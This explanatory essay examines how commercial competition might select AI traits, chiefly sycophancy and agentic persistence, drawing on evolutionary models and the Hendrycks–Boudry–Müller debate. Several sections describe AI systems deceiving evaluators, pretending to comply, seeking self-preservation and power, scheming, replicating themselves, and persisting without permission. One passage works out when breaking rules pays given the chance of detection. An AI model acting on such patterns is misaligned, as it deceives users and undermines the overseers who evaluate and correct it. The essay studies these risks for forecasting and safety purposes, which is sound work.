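# Forecasting which AI traits markets and users will select

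## What selection on AI systems means and how it can be forecast

AI systems differ in their traits, which are measurable behavioural tendencies such as how often a system sides with the user or how long it keeps working on a task. Companies copy and extend the systems that succeed and retire the ones that fail, so commercial competition can act as a form of selection, the process by which variants with some traits survive, multiply or are used more than variants without them.

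If competition works this way, forecasters may be able to predict some features of future AI systems from what companies, buyers and users reward now, much as virologists try to predict which strains of influenza will circulate next winter. Other features may depend on accidents, such as which company released first. Sycophancy and agentic persistence make good test cases because each has an obvious commercial appeal and an obvious drawback. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or support the user more than the facts warrant. Agentic persistence is its tendency to keep working towards a goal over many steps, through obstacles, without human help.

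### The conditions for selection

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes. Individuals must vary, descendants must resemble their ancestors, and different variants must propagate at different rates. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), biologists and philosophers generally accept these conditions as a reasonable summary, but some challenge their generality, mostly over the role of drift, which is change due to chance rather than a variant's traits.

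Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differential propagation) to AI. AI systems vary because companies sell different models, and customers run the same model under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's first message. Heredity requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, so models can meet this condition without having offspring. Hendrycks points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. They also adapt existing weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and imitate competitors' behaviour. Differential propagation happens when customers adopt some systems more than others and rivals copy the popular ones.

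When competitors copy a trait, it can spread beyond the product that first had it. Microsoft's Edge browser, for example, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so that technology has spread through a competitor's product as well as Google's own. An AI behaviour could spread in the same way, and market shares alone would then be a poor measure of how common it had become.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conditions for selection with a small experiment in which twenty copies of one language model answered arithmetic problems for simulated money. The copies differed only in their system prompts, so the prompt was the only thing an agent could inherit. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable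 survivors. In a neutral condition, they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. This kept variation and heredity but removed differential propagation, so any remaining change had to come from chance or from a bias in the rewriting.

Market history is very hard to use as evidence of selection because commercial AI has no neutral condition, where selection is absent, to compare it with. Suppose assistants grow more agreeable over two years. Customers may have preferred agreeable assistants, or the usual training methods may make every model more agreeable regardless of what customers want. We can't tell which from the trend alone, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts once the training methods change.

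Unlike most organisms, an AI system can also pass on what it has learned. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three mathematical models of adaptation after a change in the environment. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviours stay fixed and only their frequencies change. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on their improvements. Under what they call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare, but inherited learning removes this limit. AI products often resemble the Lamarckian case, since a company that sees users reward a trait can retrain the model it already sells. The behaviour an average user encounters can therefore change because users switch models or because a developer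 changes the model they already use. Researchers dispute whether such a process is blind or directed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting.

### Who or what does the selecting

A selector is any person or process that does the choosing, and a commercial model meets several in succession. During training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The company then tests the model and decides whether to release it. Buyers choose between the products on sale, and a buyer may be a purchasing department whose members will rarely use what they buy. Users decide which assistant to open, how long to stay and whether to come back. Regulators can forbid a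 behaviour or delay a release.

These selectors need not favour the same thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, for which the company added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on most automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It then found that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and it began restoring the old version on April 28, three days after the rollout finished.

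Someone forecasting from the thumbs data alone would have been right about this trait up to the launch and wrong by the following week. A forecast of what "the market" will select therefore needs to name a selector and a date. Lo and Zhao reach a related result in their model, where searching through more variants only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour if the evaluator aims at the wrong target. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may be slow. OpenAI's correction was quick because a single company could observe the fault and reverse it. A fault that is harder to see, or that many companies share, may take longer to correct.

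### Measuring sycophancy and persistence

Measuring sycophancy is fairly simple when a question has a right answer: the experimenter has the user object to a correct answer and counts how often the model abandons it. But much of what people bring to chatbots has no right answer, such as quarrels with a partner, moral dilemmas and emotional crises. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) built a measure for such conversations from the ratings of 877 people, who each read an exchange between a person and a chatbot and judged the chatbot's behaviour. Raters using the scale agree or disagree with eight statements on five levels. The statements cover uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint and failing to question it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). Chatbots instructed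 to flatter scored higher on all three than chatbots instructed to challenge.

The scale doesn't measure whether a chatbot's agreement is warranted. A chatbot that supports the user's viewpoint gets the same score whether or not the user is right, so someone still has to check the facts. Rehani and colleagues also found that excitement went with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. User choice could therefore raise one part of sycophancy and lower another, and a forecast for sycophancy as a whole could fail even if the reasoning behind it was sound. In an earlier review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five core ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that researchers were not checking how people perceive it. A forecast that sycophancy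 will rise has to specify which measure it uses.

Persistence is a trait of agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a file system or a web browser. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define it as the tendency to keep working until a task is complete. They note that developers deliberately prompt and train agents to persist because it improves performance on long tasks. So developers, at least, openly select for persistence.

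*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most exact trackable measure of persistence. An agent gets an objective, a target count and a limited number of steps, for example to find 100 items of a certain kind in a code repository within 180 steps. The run counts as complete only when an outside program, the verifier, has accepted at least the target number of distinct valid items, whatever the agent reports. Premature stopping means that the agent ends the run or turns to the user before that point, and false completion means that it claims to have finished when it has not. The individual items are easy or moderately hard by design, because failure on hard items might reflect inability rather than a lack of persistence. As a result, the test mostly measures stamina. Measuring persistence through obstacles, such as a missing permission, requires tasks that contain them,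 and a high score on those tasks is not always desirable.

### Three questions about the future

"Which traits will win?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

One forecasting question is whether an existing trait will spread. A forecaster can extrapolate from the trait's current share, the recent history of that share, and the record of past forecasts of the same type. Influenza forecasters mostly work on this question, predicting the shares of already circulating clades (groups of viruses with a recent common ancestor).

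Whether a new trait will arise depends on the supply of variation. Usage trends cannot predict this, because a trait that does not exist yet has no share to extrapolate. Before 2022, for example, trends in chatbot usage could not have shown how agents would behave when left alone with a file system for a day, since hardly anyone had built such agents. To forecast new traits, it helps to know what developers are trying to build and what their methods tend to produce by accident.

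Even when a trait is nearly certain to succeed, predicting which company's model will lead can be close to guesswork. If several laboratories are about to release persistent coding agents and customers clearly want them, persistence will spread, but which product leads may depend on a launch date or a distribution deal.

Charlebois (2023), in *Quantitative systems-based prediction of antimicrobial resistance evolution*, supplies two terms that help to keep these questions apart. A process is predictable, in this usage, if a probability distribution over its outcomes exists and someone can derive it or estimate it. It is repeatable if the same outcome tends to recur. Drawing from a shuffled deck of cards is perfectly predictable in the first sense, since every card has a chance of 1 in 52, and hardly repeatable at all. Charlebois measures repeatability by entropy,

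H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i; the lower the entropy, the more repeatable the process. With logarithms to base 2, four companies with equal chances of leading a market give an entropy of 2 bits. If one company has an 85% chance and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits.

Predictability in this sense is easy to achieve. A forecaster who correctly gives each of four companies a 25% chance meets the definition, but the forecast doesn't help anyone choose between them. A practical forecast should also beat a naive baseline, a rule that uses no theory, such as "next year's shares will equal this year's". Some features of an outcome may be easier to forecast than others. In microbes, separate populations exposed to the same drug evolve similar resistance more often than identical mutations, because many different mutations have similar effects. By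 analogy, developers have many ways to make an assistant agreeable, so its agreeableness may be easier to forecast than the model or training recipe that produces it.

### The arithmetic of a growing share

For a trait that already exists, the simplest forecast assumes a constant growth advantage. Let the use of one variant grow at a rate a and the use of its competitors at a rate b, and write s = a − b for the difference. The ratio of the variant's use to that of its competitors then multiplies by e^(st) over a time t. If x is the variant's share of the total, that ratio is x/(1 − x), and its natural logarithm goes by the name of logit x. Hence

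logit x(t) = logit x(0) + st.

The growth of the market as a whole drops out, and only the difference between the two rates matters.

A variant with a 10% share and an advantage of 0.20 a month starts with a logit of −2.20, which rises by 0.20 every month. If the advantage lasts, the share is about 17% after three months, 27% after six, 55% after twelve and 93% after twenty-four. If the advantage instead disappears after three months because competitors copy whatever made the variant attractive, the share stays at about 17%. The two histories are identical up to month three, so forecasting further growth at that point requires some reason beyond the measured shares to think that the advantage will last.

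Small errors in s have a similar effect. If the true advantage is 0.15 or 0.25 instead of 0.20, the share after three months is 15% or 19%, a difference a customer survey could easily miss. After a year it is 40% or 69%. How good a forecaster seems therefore depends heavily on the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead they are predicting. Influenza forecasters cannot choose a short horizon because health authorities pick vaccine strains about nine months before the season when people will need them (Meijers, Ruchnewitz and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*).

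Meijers and colleagues estimate a clade's relative fitness by dividing the rate at which its share changes by the share itself. With only two variants, this equals s(1 − x), where s is the variant's advantage over its competitor and x is its share, so it shrinks as the variant spreads. In the example, it falls from 0.18 a month to 0.09 by the time the share reaches 55%, although s stays constant. An analyst who tracks percentage growth in an AI product's share could mistake this decline for waning appeal. On a logit scale, the share follows a straight line while the advantage is constant and bends if the advantage falls.

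### When chance decides

The growth equation has no room for luck. Population geneticists add it by asking for the probability of fixation, the chance that a variant eventually replaces all its competitors. In the standard model each generation is a random sample from the one before, with a constant number of individuals N. A neutral variant, one with no advantage or disadvantage, then has a probability of fixation equal to its current share. The simulations in *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* start each mutation at a share of one half, for instance, which gives a neutral mutation a 50% chance. For a variant that starts at a share p and has an advantage s, the probability is approximately

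(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Here s is an advantage per generation, so its values are not comparable with the monthly figures above.

With p = 0.10 and s = 0.05, the formula gives the better variant a fixation probability of about 0.21 in a population of 20, 0.63 in a population of 100 and almost 1 in a population of 1,000. In the population of 20, the advantage doubles the variant's neutral chance of 0.10, but it still loses about four times in five because its competitor starts with 90% of the population. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that drift dominates when s is far below 1/N and selection dominates when s is far above it. For a population of 20, 1/N is 0.05, which equals s in this example.

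Even in a large population, most new variants die out by accident while they are rare. If the same variant starts as a single copy among 1,000, its chance of fixation is only about 0.095. Good ideas in AI may well disappear in the same way before anyone has measured their appeal.

Chance may matter even though many millions of people use AI assistants. The N that governs drift is an effective number, which Joshi and colleagues note is almost always smaller than the headcount. In a market, the nearest equivalent is the number of independent decisions that determine which variants continue. When a company replaces its default model, one decision switches millions of users on the same day. If a few companies make most such decisions, and watch one another while making them, the market may resemble the population of 20 more than the population of 1,000.

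This is an analogy, and the figure of 0.21 is not a forecast for any product. Executives do not pick models at random from last year's range. They can reverse a bad choice, as OpenAI did, and a losing company can adopt the winner's trait. The formula also assumes that the competing variants do not change the size of the population. An assistant that attracts people who had never used one would break this assumption. Joshi and colleagues show that fixation probabilities can change substantially when variants do affect population size, and that an early boost, while the variant is still rare, matters most. The general direction of the biological result still carries over to AI systems, so for a given advantage, luck matters more when there are fewer independent decisions.

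### Traits that move together

Selection on one trait can also change another that no selector cares about. Biologists call such traits correlated, and the rule for the response, which follows from work by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, is short. The change in an unselected trait equals the strength of selection on the selected trait multiplied by the heritable covariance between the two, that is, by how far they vary together in what variants pass on:

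Δz_B = G_AB × β_A.

Here A is the selected trait, β_A is the strength of selection on it, G_AB is the covariance between traits A and B, and Δz_B is the change in the average of B over one generation. With both traits in units of their standard deviations, a selection strength of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.5 would move B by 0.1 standard deviations per generation. A negative covariance would move B in the opposite direction, and a covariance of zero would leave it unchanged.

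One market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated charged agents for each token (a short unit of text) they wrote but not for mistakes. Answers became shorter and less accurate, because models get more sums right when they write out their working. Sycophancy may be linked to warmth in a similar way. Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, so users who choose an assistant for its warmth might get more flattery without asking for it. However, their finding concerns impressions of single conversations, while the G in the formula describes how traits vary together in what successive models inherit, and developers can change that relationship. If a company trains for both warmth and candour, a forecast that relies on the old correlation will be wrong for its models.

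## Theoretical arguments about which traits competition favours

Variation, heredity and differential propagation are enough for selection to occur, but they do not determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI systems that automate human work, deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that people breed AI much as they breed dogs, so the traits that spread will be the ones people want. The two positions differ less on sycophancy, because people often want it.

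### From competition to selfish behaviour

Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken developers' control over which systems survive, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that helps a system propagate its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions.

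His account begins with a company that lets an AI system run its advertising and, after months without a mistake, stops checking the output. The company then gives the system broader tasks, perhaps with access to bank accounts or the power to hire and fire. Companies and armed forces that refuse to delegate in this way fall behind, so selection favours systems that work well without supervision. This reasoning applies directly to agentic persistence, since an agent that keeps stopping to ask for help saves its owner little labour.

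Hendrycks then turns to constraints. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than a system told not to get caught, and he expects the second to do better in general. Whether it does depends on detection. Suppose an undetected violation gains g, a detected one costs L, and the chance of detection is q. Breaking the rule then pays on average only if

(1 − q)g > qL, or equivalently q < g/(g + L).

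If an undetected violation gains 10 and a detected one loses 90, violations become unprofitable once customers, auditors or courts catch more than one in ten. Hendrycks allows for this, since one of his examples is a system that risks getting caught only if the fines do not exceed the profits. Predicting whether competition favours violations in a particular market therefore requires estimates of q, the chance of getting caught, and L, the resulting loss.

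Training favours deception where trainers are mistaken, because they reward answers they believe to be true, including false ones. Hendrycks names sycophancy as a likely result. He also expects selection for self-preservation, because a system deeply embedded in a company's daily operations is more likely to be running in a few years than one that is easy to switch off. Power-seeking can spread because a system with more resources and influence is better at achieving what its owner wants, which encourages further adoption.

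These predictions depend on different groups doing the selecting, so they need not all hold. Sycophancy requires only that raters hold some false beliefs, which is common. Power-seeking spreads only if owners keep rewarding a system as it gains influence over them, which is a much stronger assumption.

Evolution also produces altruism, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it could protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer, so he expects it to fail once AI systems are far more capable than humans. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives, would lead AI systems to help one another. He puts more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish systems. Without them, he argues, developers who build altruistic systems will lose to those who build less altruistic ones. That conclusion assumes that nobody can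 keep the less altruistic systems off the market.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but think those conditions cover too many different processes to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions according to how closely they resemble the textbook case. In the textbook case, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents, variations are mostly small, and a small variation usually changes the chance of success only slightly. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival lineages, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich regard this foresight as the most important difference, and argue that a process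 resembles blind evolution less as intelligent agents take more control of it.

Boudry and Friederich offer domestication as a better comparison. Farm animals may also compete fiercely to breed, but the farmer decides which ones do and can favour docile animals. Companies, customers and regulators likewise want AI systems that obey and cooperate. Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, two other risk-prone technologies, and conclude that ruthless competition between producers need not lead to selfish or domineering products. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, selection could favour the traits he fears.

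The disagreement is about whether selection in the AI market is more like breeding on a farm or natural selection in the wild, and the answer may differ by trait. Farmers can breed against aggression because aggressive animals are easy to recognise, and companies can select against rudeness in AI for the same reason. It is much less clear that companies can select against subtle deception, since their evaluators may mistakenly reward the most convincing deceivers.

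### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues' distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios appeared in PNAS in April 2026. In an ecosystem, they argue, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple digital organisms. They do not think breeding is safe either. According to a figure from the paper, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders of animals and plants selected traits that left their control over reproduction intact, whereas AI developers will probably select for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control.

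In the equation for correlated traits, this claim means that capability and resistance to control have a positive covariance. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* responds with the example of chess programs, which now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. This shows that the covariance can be close to zero for one kind of capability. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can write code and spend money.

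The two sides also disagree about the effect of having many selectors. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues as arguing that once anyone can copy and modify a model, users, hobbyists and competitors all shape its success, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility while a platform further down the line selects for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced the medieval crop varieties and the dog breeds without a central programme, and their different preferences led to many different animals. He concludes that diverse selectors make convergence on one selfish type less likely.

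Having no single party select AI traits can prevent convergence only if the many separate selectors want different things. If most users enjoy being agreed with, millions of independent choices will still push assistants in the same direction.

Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said the paper he was answering had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry*, citing experiments in which AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit prompting and had copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They argued that regulators should not wait for certainty when the stakes are this high. They also pointed out that evaluators can judge a complex system only by its observable behaviour, so they may miss rare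 catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that evaluators will see mostly outward behaviour, but noted that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also objected that precaution can itself cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In a separate letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) pointed out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. Forecasters likewise cannot score a prediction about "going feral" without an agreed sign that it has happened.

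### Traits that please users and harm them

Domestication can still produce traits that people choose and later regret. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when humans bred sugar beet for more sucrose, or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Boudry thinks that calling the plants manipulators adds nothing to the explanation. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, and he attributes the harm to their pursuit of profit. He expects the same of AI systems that people breed for engagement. He also lists sycophancy among the results of domestication, describing today's systems as obedient and helpful "to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic".

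Both sides initially forecast that a trait that users like but that harms them will spread for as long as the people doing the choosing keep rewarding it. Calling this breeding or manipulation does not change the predicted share.

Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about what happens once people notice that an AI trait is harmful. He expects companies to retrain their models and select against the trait in later releases, as he says they already do when models appear to deceive. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update fits this pattern. Müller and colleagues expect correction to become harder as developers lose control over how models are copied. They also warn that any imperfect control measure selects for traits that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Researchers could test these expectations by tracking sycophancy after developers try to remove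 it. It should stay low if Boudry is right, but return in forms that the developers' tests do not measure if the comparison with antibiotics holds.

Customers want an AI agent to persist when it meets a broken link or a failing test, but to stop when it lacks permission. If the same disposition makes an agent persist in both situations, selecting for persistence through technical obstacles will also make agents more likely to continue without permission, unless someone explicitly selects against that.

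### Different motives behind the same behaviour

The debate so far concerns how AI systems behave, but forecasts about new situations also depend on why they behave that way. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared a developer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates include "saints", who want to help the child; "sycophants", who do whatever will win the child's approval; and "schemers", who have plans of their own. All three may do well in the interview. Cotra warned that training powerful models on human approval could produce sycophants or schemers.

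Cotra made this forecast more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it anticipated much of the later concern about flattery. However, her term "sycophant" describes a model's motive, while tests of sycophancy measure behaviour. A model that seeks approval would flatter a user who enjoys flattery but contradict one who admires candour. Evidence that models flatter people is therefore consistent with her forecast but does not show that they seek approval.

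Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a general model of selection in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). It describes cognitive patterns, such as motives or habits, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains or loses influence depending on whether the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it or a company to deploy the AI that contains it. We should therefore expect AIs to have patterns that cause their own selection.

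Very different motives can meet this condition. One model might pursue high reward for its own sake. Another might pursue some distant goal and behave well in training because it needs to be deployed to achieve it. A third might have no overall goal, only a patchwork of habits that together earn high scores. If all three behave identically throughout training, Bayes' rule shows how little an observer learns from watching them:

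P(M₁ | B) / P(M₂ | B) = P(M₁) / P(M₂).

Here M₁ and M₂ are two motives that would both produce behaviour B. Observing B therefore does not change their relative probability.

For this reason Mallen and Shlegeris combine selection with assumptions about which patterns training is likely to produce in the first place, for example because they are simple. They acknowledge that their basic model omits some factors, including developers' deliberate attempts to instil the motives they want. Forecasters can use the model to make predictions about conditions that resemble training, but it gives much weaker guidance elsewhere. For example, an assistant that agrees with users out of habit and one that seeks high ratings may be indistinguishable today but could behave very differently once raters begin to reward disagreement.

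Boudry doubts that current language models have motives of this sort. He argues that a deceptive moth survives by deceiving, whereas a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This seems right for a single isolated conversation. It is less convincing when companies train on users' ratings, because the patterns behind highly rated answers then become more influential in the next version, even though no individual model benefits.

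### Help that selection can reward

Verbal arguments on both sides are vague about the conditions under which they hold. Two mathematical papers from November 2026 state some of these conditions explicitly, including when selection would favour AI systems that help people even when doing so puts the systems at a disadvantage.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lineages of AI systems that share the same weights or infrastructure. In each generation, which they define as one cycle of training and deployment, every copy in a lineage takes one of two actions. The aligned action helps humans and costs the copy a fraction c of the resources it could have spent on replication. The self-directed action spends everything on replication. With probability p, a failure then strikes all copies of the lineage at once. Humans can restore some of them, and they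 restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. If humans offer no other reward and the lineage cannot restore itself, the share of aligned actions that maximises its long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1),

for s above one half, with negative values counting as 0 and values above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance against shared failures. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful copies receive through human error.

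For p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the aligned share is 20% if humans judge perfectly, about 15% if they judge correctly 95% of the time, and zero if their accuracy is below roughly 86%. If a lineage can recover from failures on its own, selection favours even less help. Lo and Zhao also show that when humans cannot tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones (s = 1/2), selection favours no alignment, however much people benefit, because a benefit that reaches every competitor equally gives none of them an advantage.

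The same logic may apply to honest advice. An assistant that talks a user out of a bad investment gains nothing in the market unless the user recognises the help and rewards that assistant for it. Users enjoy flattery immediately but may not see the value of candour until a year later, if ever. Careful evaluation also takes effort, and Lo and Zhao find that when everyone shares its benefits equally, those who do it lose ground to those who do not. Customers might similarly leave the testing of assistants to one another.

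Regulators or companies could penalise bad behaviour directly, but in Lo and Zhao's model a heavier penalty is not always better. They compare systems that comply with a rule, ignore it or only pretend to comply. In their example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misclassify one system in ten. The penalty further reduces the growth of any system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. Compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore the rule grow fastest. Above it, pretenders do, because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake, while successful pretenders avoid the penalty. At a penalty of 90%, pretenders keep 85% of their potential growth and compliant systems keep 82%. Similarly, a harsh penalty for failing a flawed sycophancy test could favour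 assistants whose flattery the test doesn't detect.

### Tasks, rules and shared risk

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a conflict that is central to persistence, between finishing a task and observing a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards either the task action or the conduct action, and the same one for every copy in the lineage. Copies that took the rewarded action produce m successors each, and the others produce none. If the environment rewards the task with probability p and a share f of the copies pursues it, the expected logarithmic growth of the lineage is

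log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) to zero gives f = p. When the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule. Each copy earns a reward only 68% of the time and would do better by always pursuing the task. But if every copy did that, the lineage would disappear the first time the environment rewarded following the rule, on average after five generations. Smaller departures from f = p also slow growth. After 100 generations, a lineage with 90% of its copies pursuing the task will be about 1% as large as the lineage with 80%.

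These exact figures depend on strong assumptions. Companies do not usually abandon a whole family of models after one bad outcome, and customers judge their own copies separately. Brennan and colleagues show that if the rewarded action is common to all copies only half the time, the best share rises from 80% to 88%. With no common risk, always pursuing the task is best.

A less fragile result concerns training environments where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task. There p equals 1, and selection favours agents that always pursue the task, whatever objectives their developers gave them. If developers train agents mainly on task completion, this is a reason to expect the agents to persist even when a rule requires them to stop. Experience in an environment that also rewards good conduct can counteract this tendency. In the version of the model where agents remember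 all their past experience, agents with more experience of the second kind need proportionally more task-only training before they lose the good conduct they learned, although occasional violations can begin earlier.

### The size and timing of the effect

Even a correct prediction about direction may be of little use without a date. Lo and Zhao's coevolution paper includes a version of the logit equation that allows for shared failures. The average slope is still the difference between two types' growth rates, here called Δ, but random fluctuations around the line grow with the square root of the number of generations, so they can hide a small advantage for a long time. If the better type starts at a fraction z of its competitor's size, the expected time until it catches up is at least

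log(1/z)/Δ

generations.

A type that starts at one hundredth of its competitor's size, with an advantage of 0.05 per generation, needs at least 92 generations on average to catch up. Lo and Zhao assume that a generation lasts between three months and a year, so the minimum is 23 to 92 years. With an advantage of 0.5, it falls to about nine generations, or two to nine years. The direction is the same in both forecasts, but only the slower one would be irrelevant to most decisions that a company or government makes today.

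Simulations in the same paper show that early evidence can be misleading. Lo and Zhao start with a population in which human control has made alignment common, then remove the control. The average aligned share was still at least 87% during the first 50 AI generations, but its eventual value was between 20% and 48%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to that value.

These delays assume Darwinian evolution, in which types change only in frequency. Lo and Zhao prove in their companion paper on adaptation that, if learning is fast enough, Lamarckian evolution reaches a demanding target in fewer generations on average, and agent-directed evolution in fewer still. A trait could therefore spread within weeks if a company retrains a popular assistant, or take centuries under Darwinian evolution.

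Chance can affect whether selection strengthens or weakens alignment. In one version of the coevolution model, a larger human population can restore more AI systems, which makes alignment more valuable to those systems. Greater alignment then helps the human population grow. This loop can also run in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with identical parameters and starting conditions, varying only the sequence of shared failures. In 52% of them, alignment became strong enough within ten human generations to secure continued human population growth. They caution that the model's parameters are hard to estimate and that its thresholds are theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

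Even precise growth rates would not show which selector will dominate. Brennan and colleagues summarise the environment in a single reward frequency, which they note does not specify who evaluates the agent or by what criteria. Experimenters can decide this themselves, as Pilgrim and colleagues did when they made profit the only criterion in their simulated market. For a commercial assistant, only observation can show how much weight each selector carries.

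## Influenza forecasts tested against past seasons

Virologists have tracked selection on influenza for decades, and since 2014 several groups have checked forecasts against how the virus later evolved. Most of this work concerns H3N2, a subtype of influenza A named for two proteins on its surface, hemagglutinin and neuraminidase. People who have had influenza or a vaccine carry antibodies that recognise these proteins, chiefly hemagglutinin. Mutations in the places where antibodies bind, called epitopes, help the virus infect people who were immune to its predecessors. Selection for these mutations is strong and persistent, and virologists know roughly which parts of hemagglutinin it affects, so H3N2 ought to be a favourable case for forecasting.

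Vaccine production is slow, so experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) must choose strains long before the season, and a new strain can displace the circulating ones within months. *The challenges of vaccine strain selection* (Perofsky and Nelson, 2020) reports that the H3N2 strain in the vaccine had failed to match the circulating viruses in six of the previous fifteen seasons. *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution* (Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) puts the average effectiveness of the H3N2 component at 33% between 2004 and 2015, compared with 61% for the H1N1 component. Wrong forecasts only partly explain the low H3N2 effectiveness, because the vaccine strain can also mutate while manufacturers grow it in eggs.

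Forecasters test their methods on past seasons so that they don't have to wait a year for each result. They pick a date, give the method only earlier data, and compare the forecast with the viruses that circulated a year later. They repeat this for many dates and average the errors. The average means little by itself because H3N2 hemagglutinin changes by only about 3.6 amino acids a year, so even a forecast of no change will look fairly accurate.

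### Forecasts from mutations and from family trees

Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published the original fitness model for influenza in 2014. As Meijers and colleagues describe it, amino acid changes inside the epitopes count in a strain's favour, since they may help it to escape antibodies. Changes elsewhere count against it, since they are more likely to damage the protein. The model multiplies each strain's present share by a growth factor and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

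x̂ᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ(t) e^(fⱼ).

Here xᵢ(t) is the share of strain i this season, x̂ᵢ(t + 1) is its forecast share next season, and fᵢ is its estimated fitness. With two strains, the formula reduces to the logit equation, with f₁ − f₂ in place of st. A strain with a 20% share and a fitness advantage of 1 would have a share of about 40% a year later.

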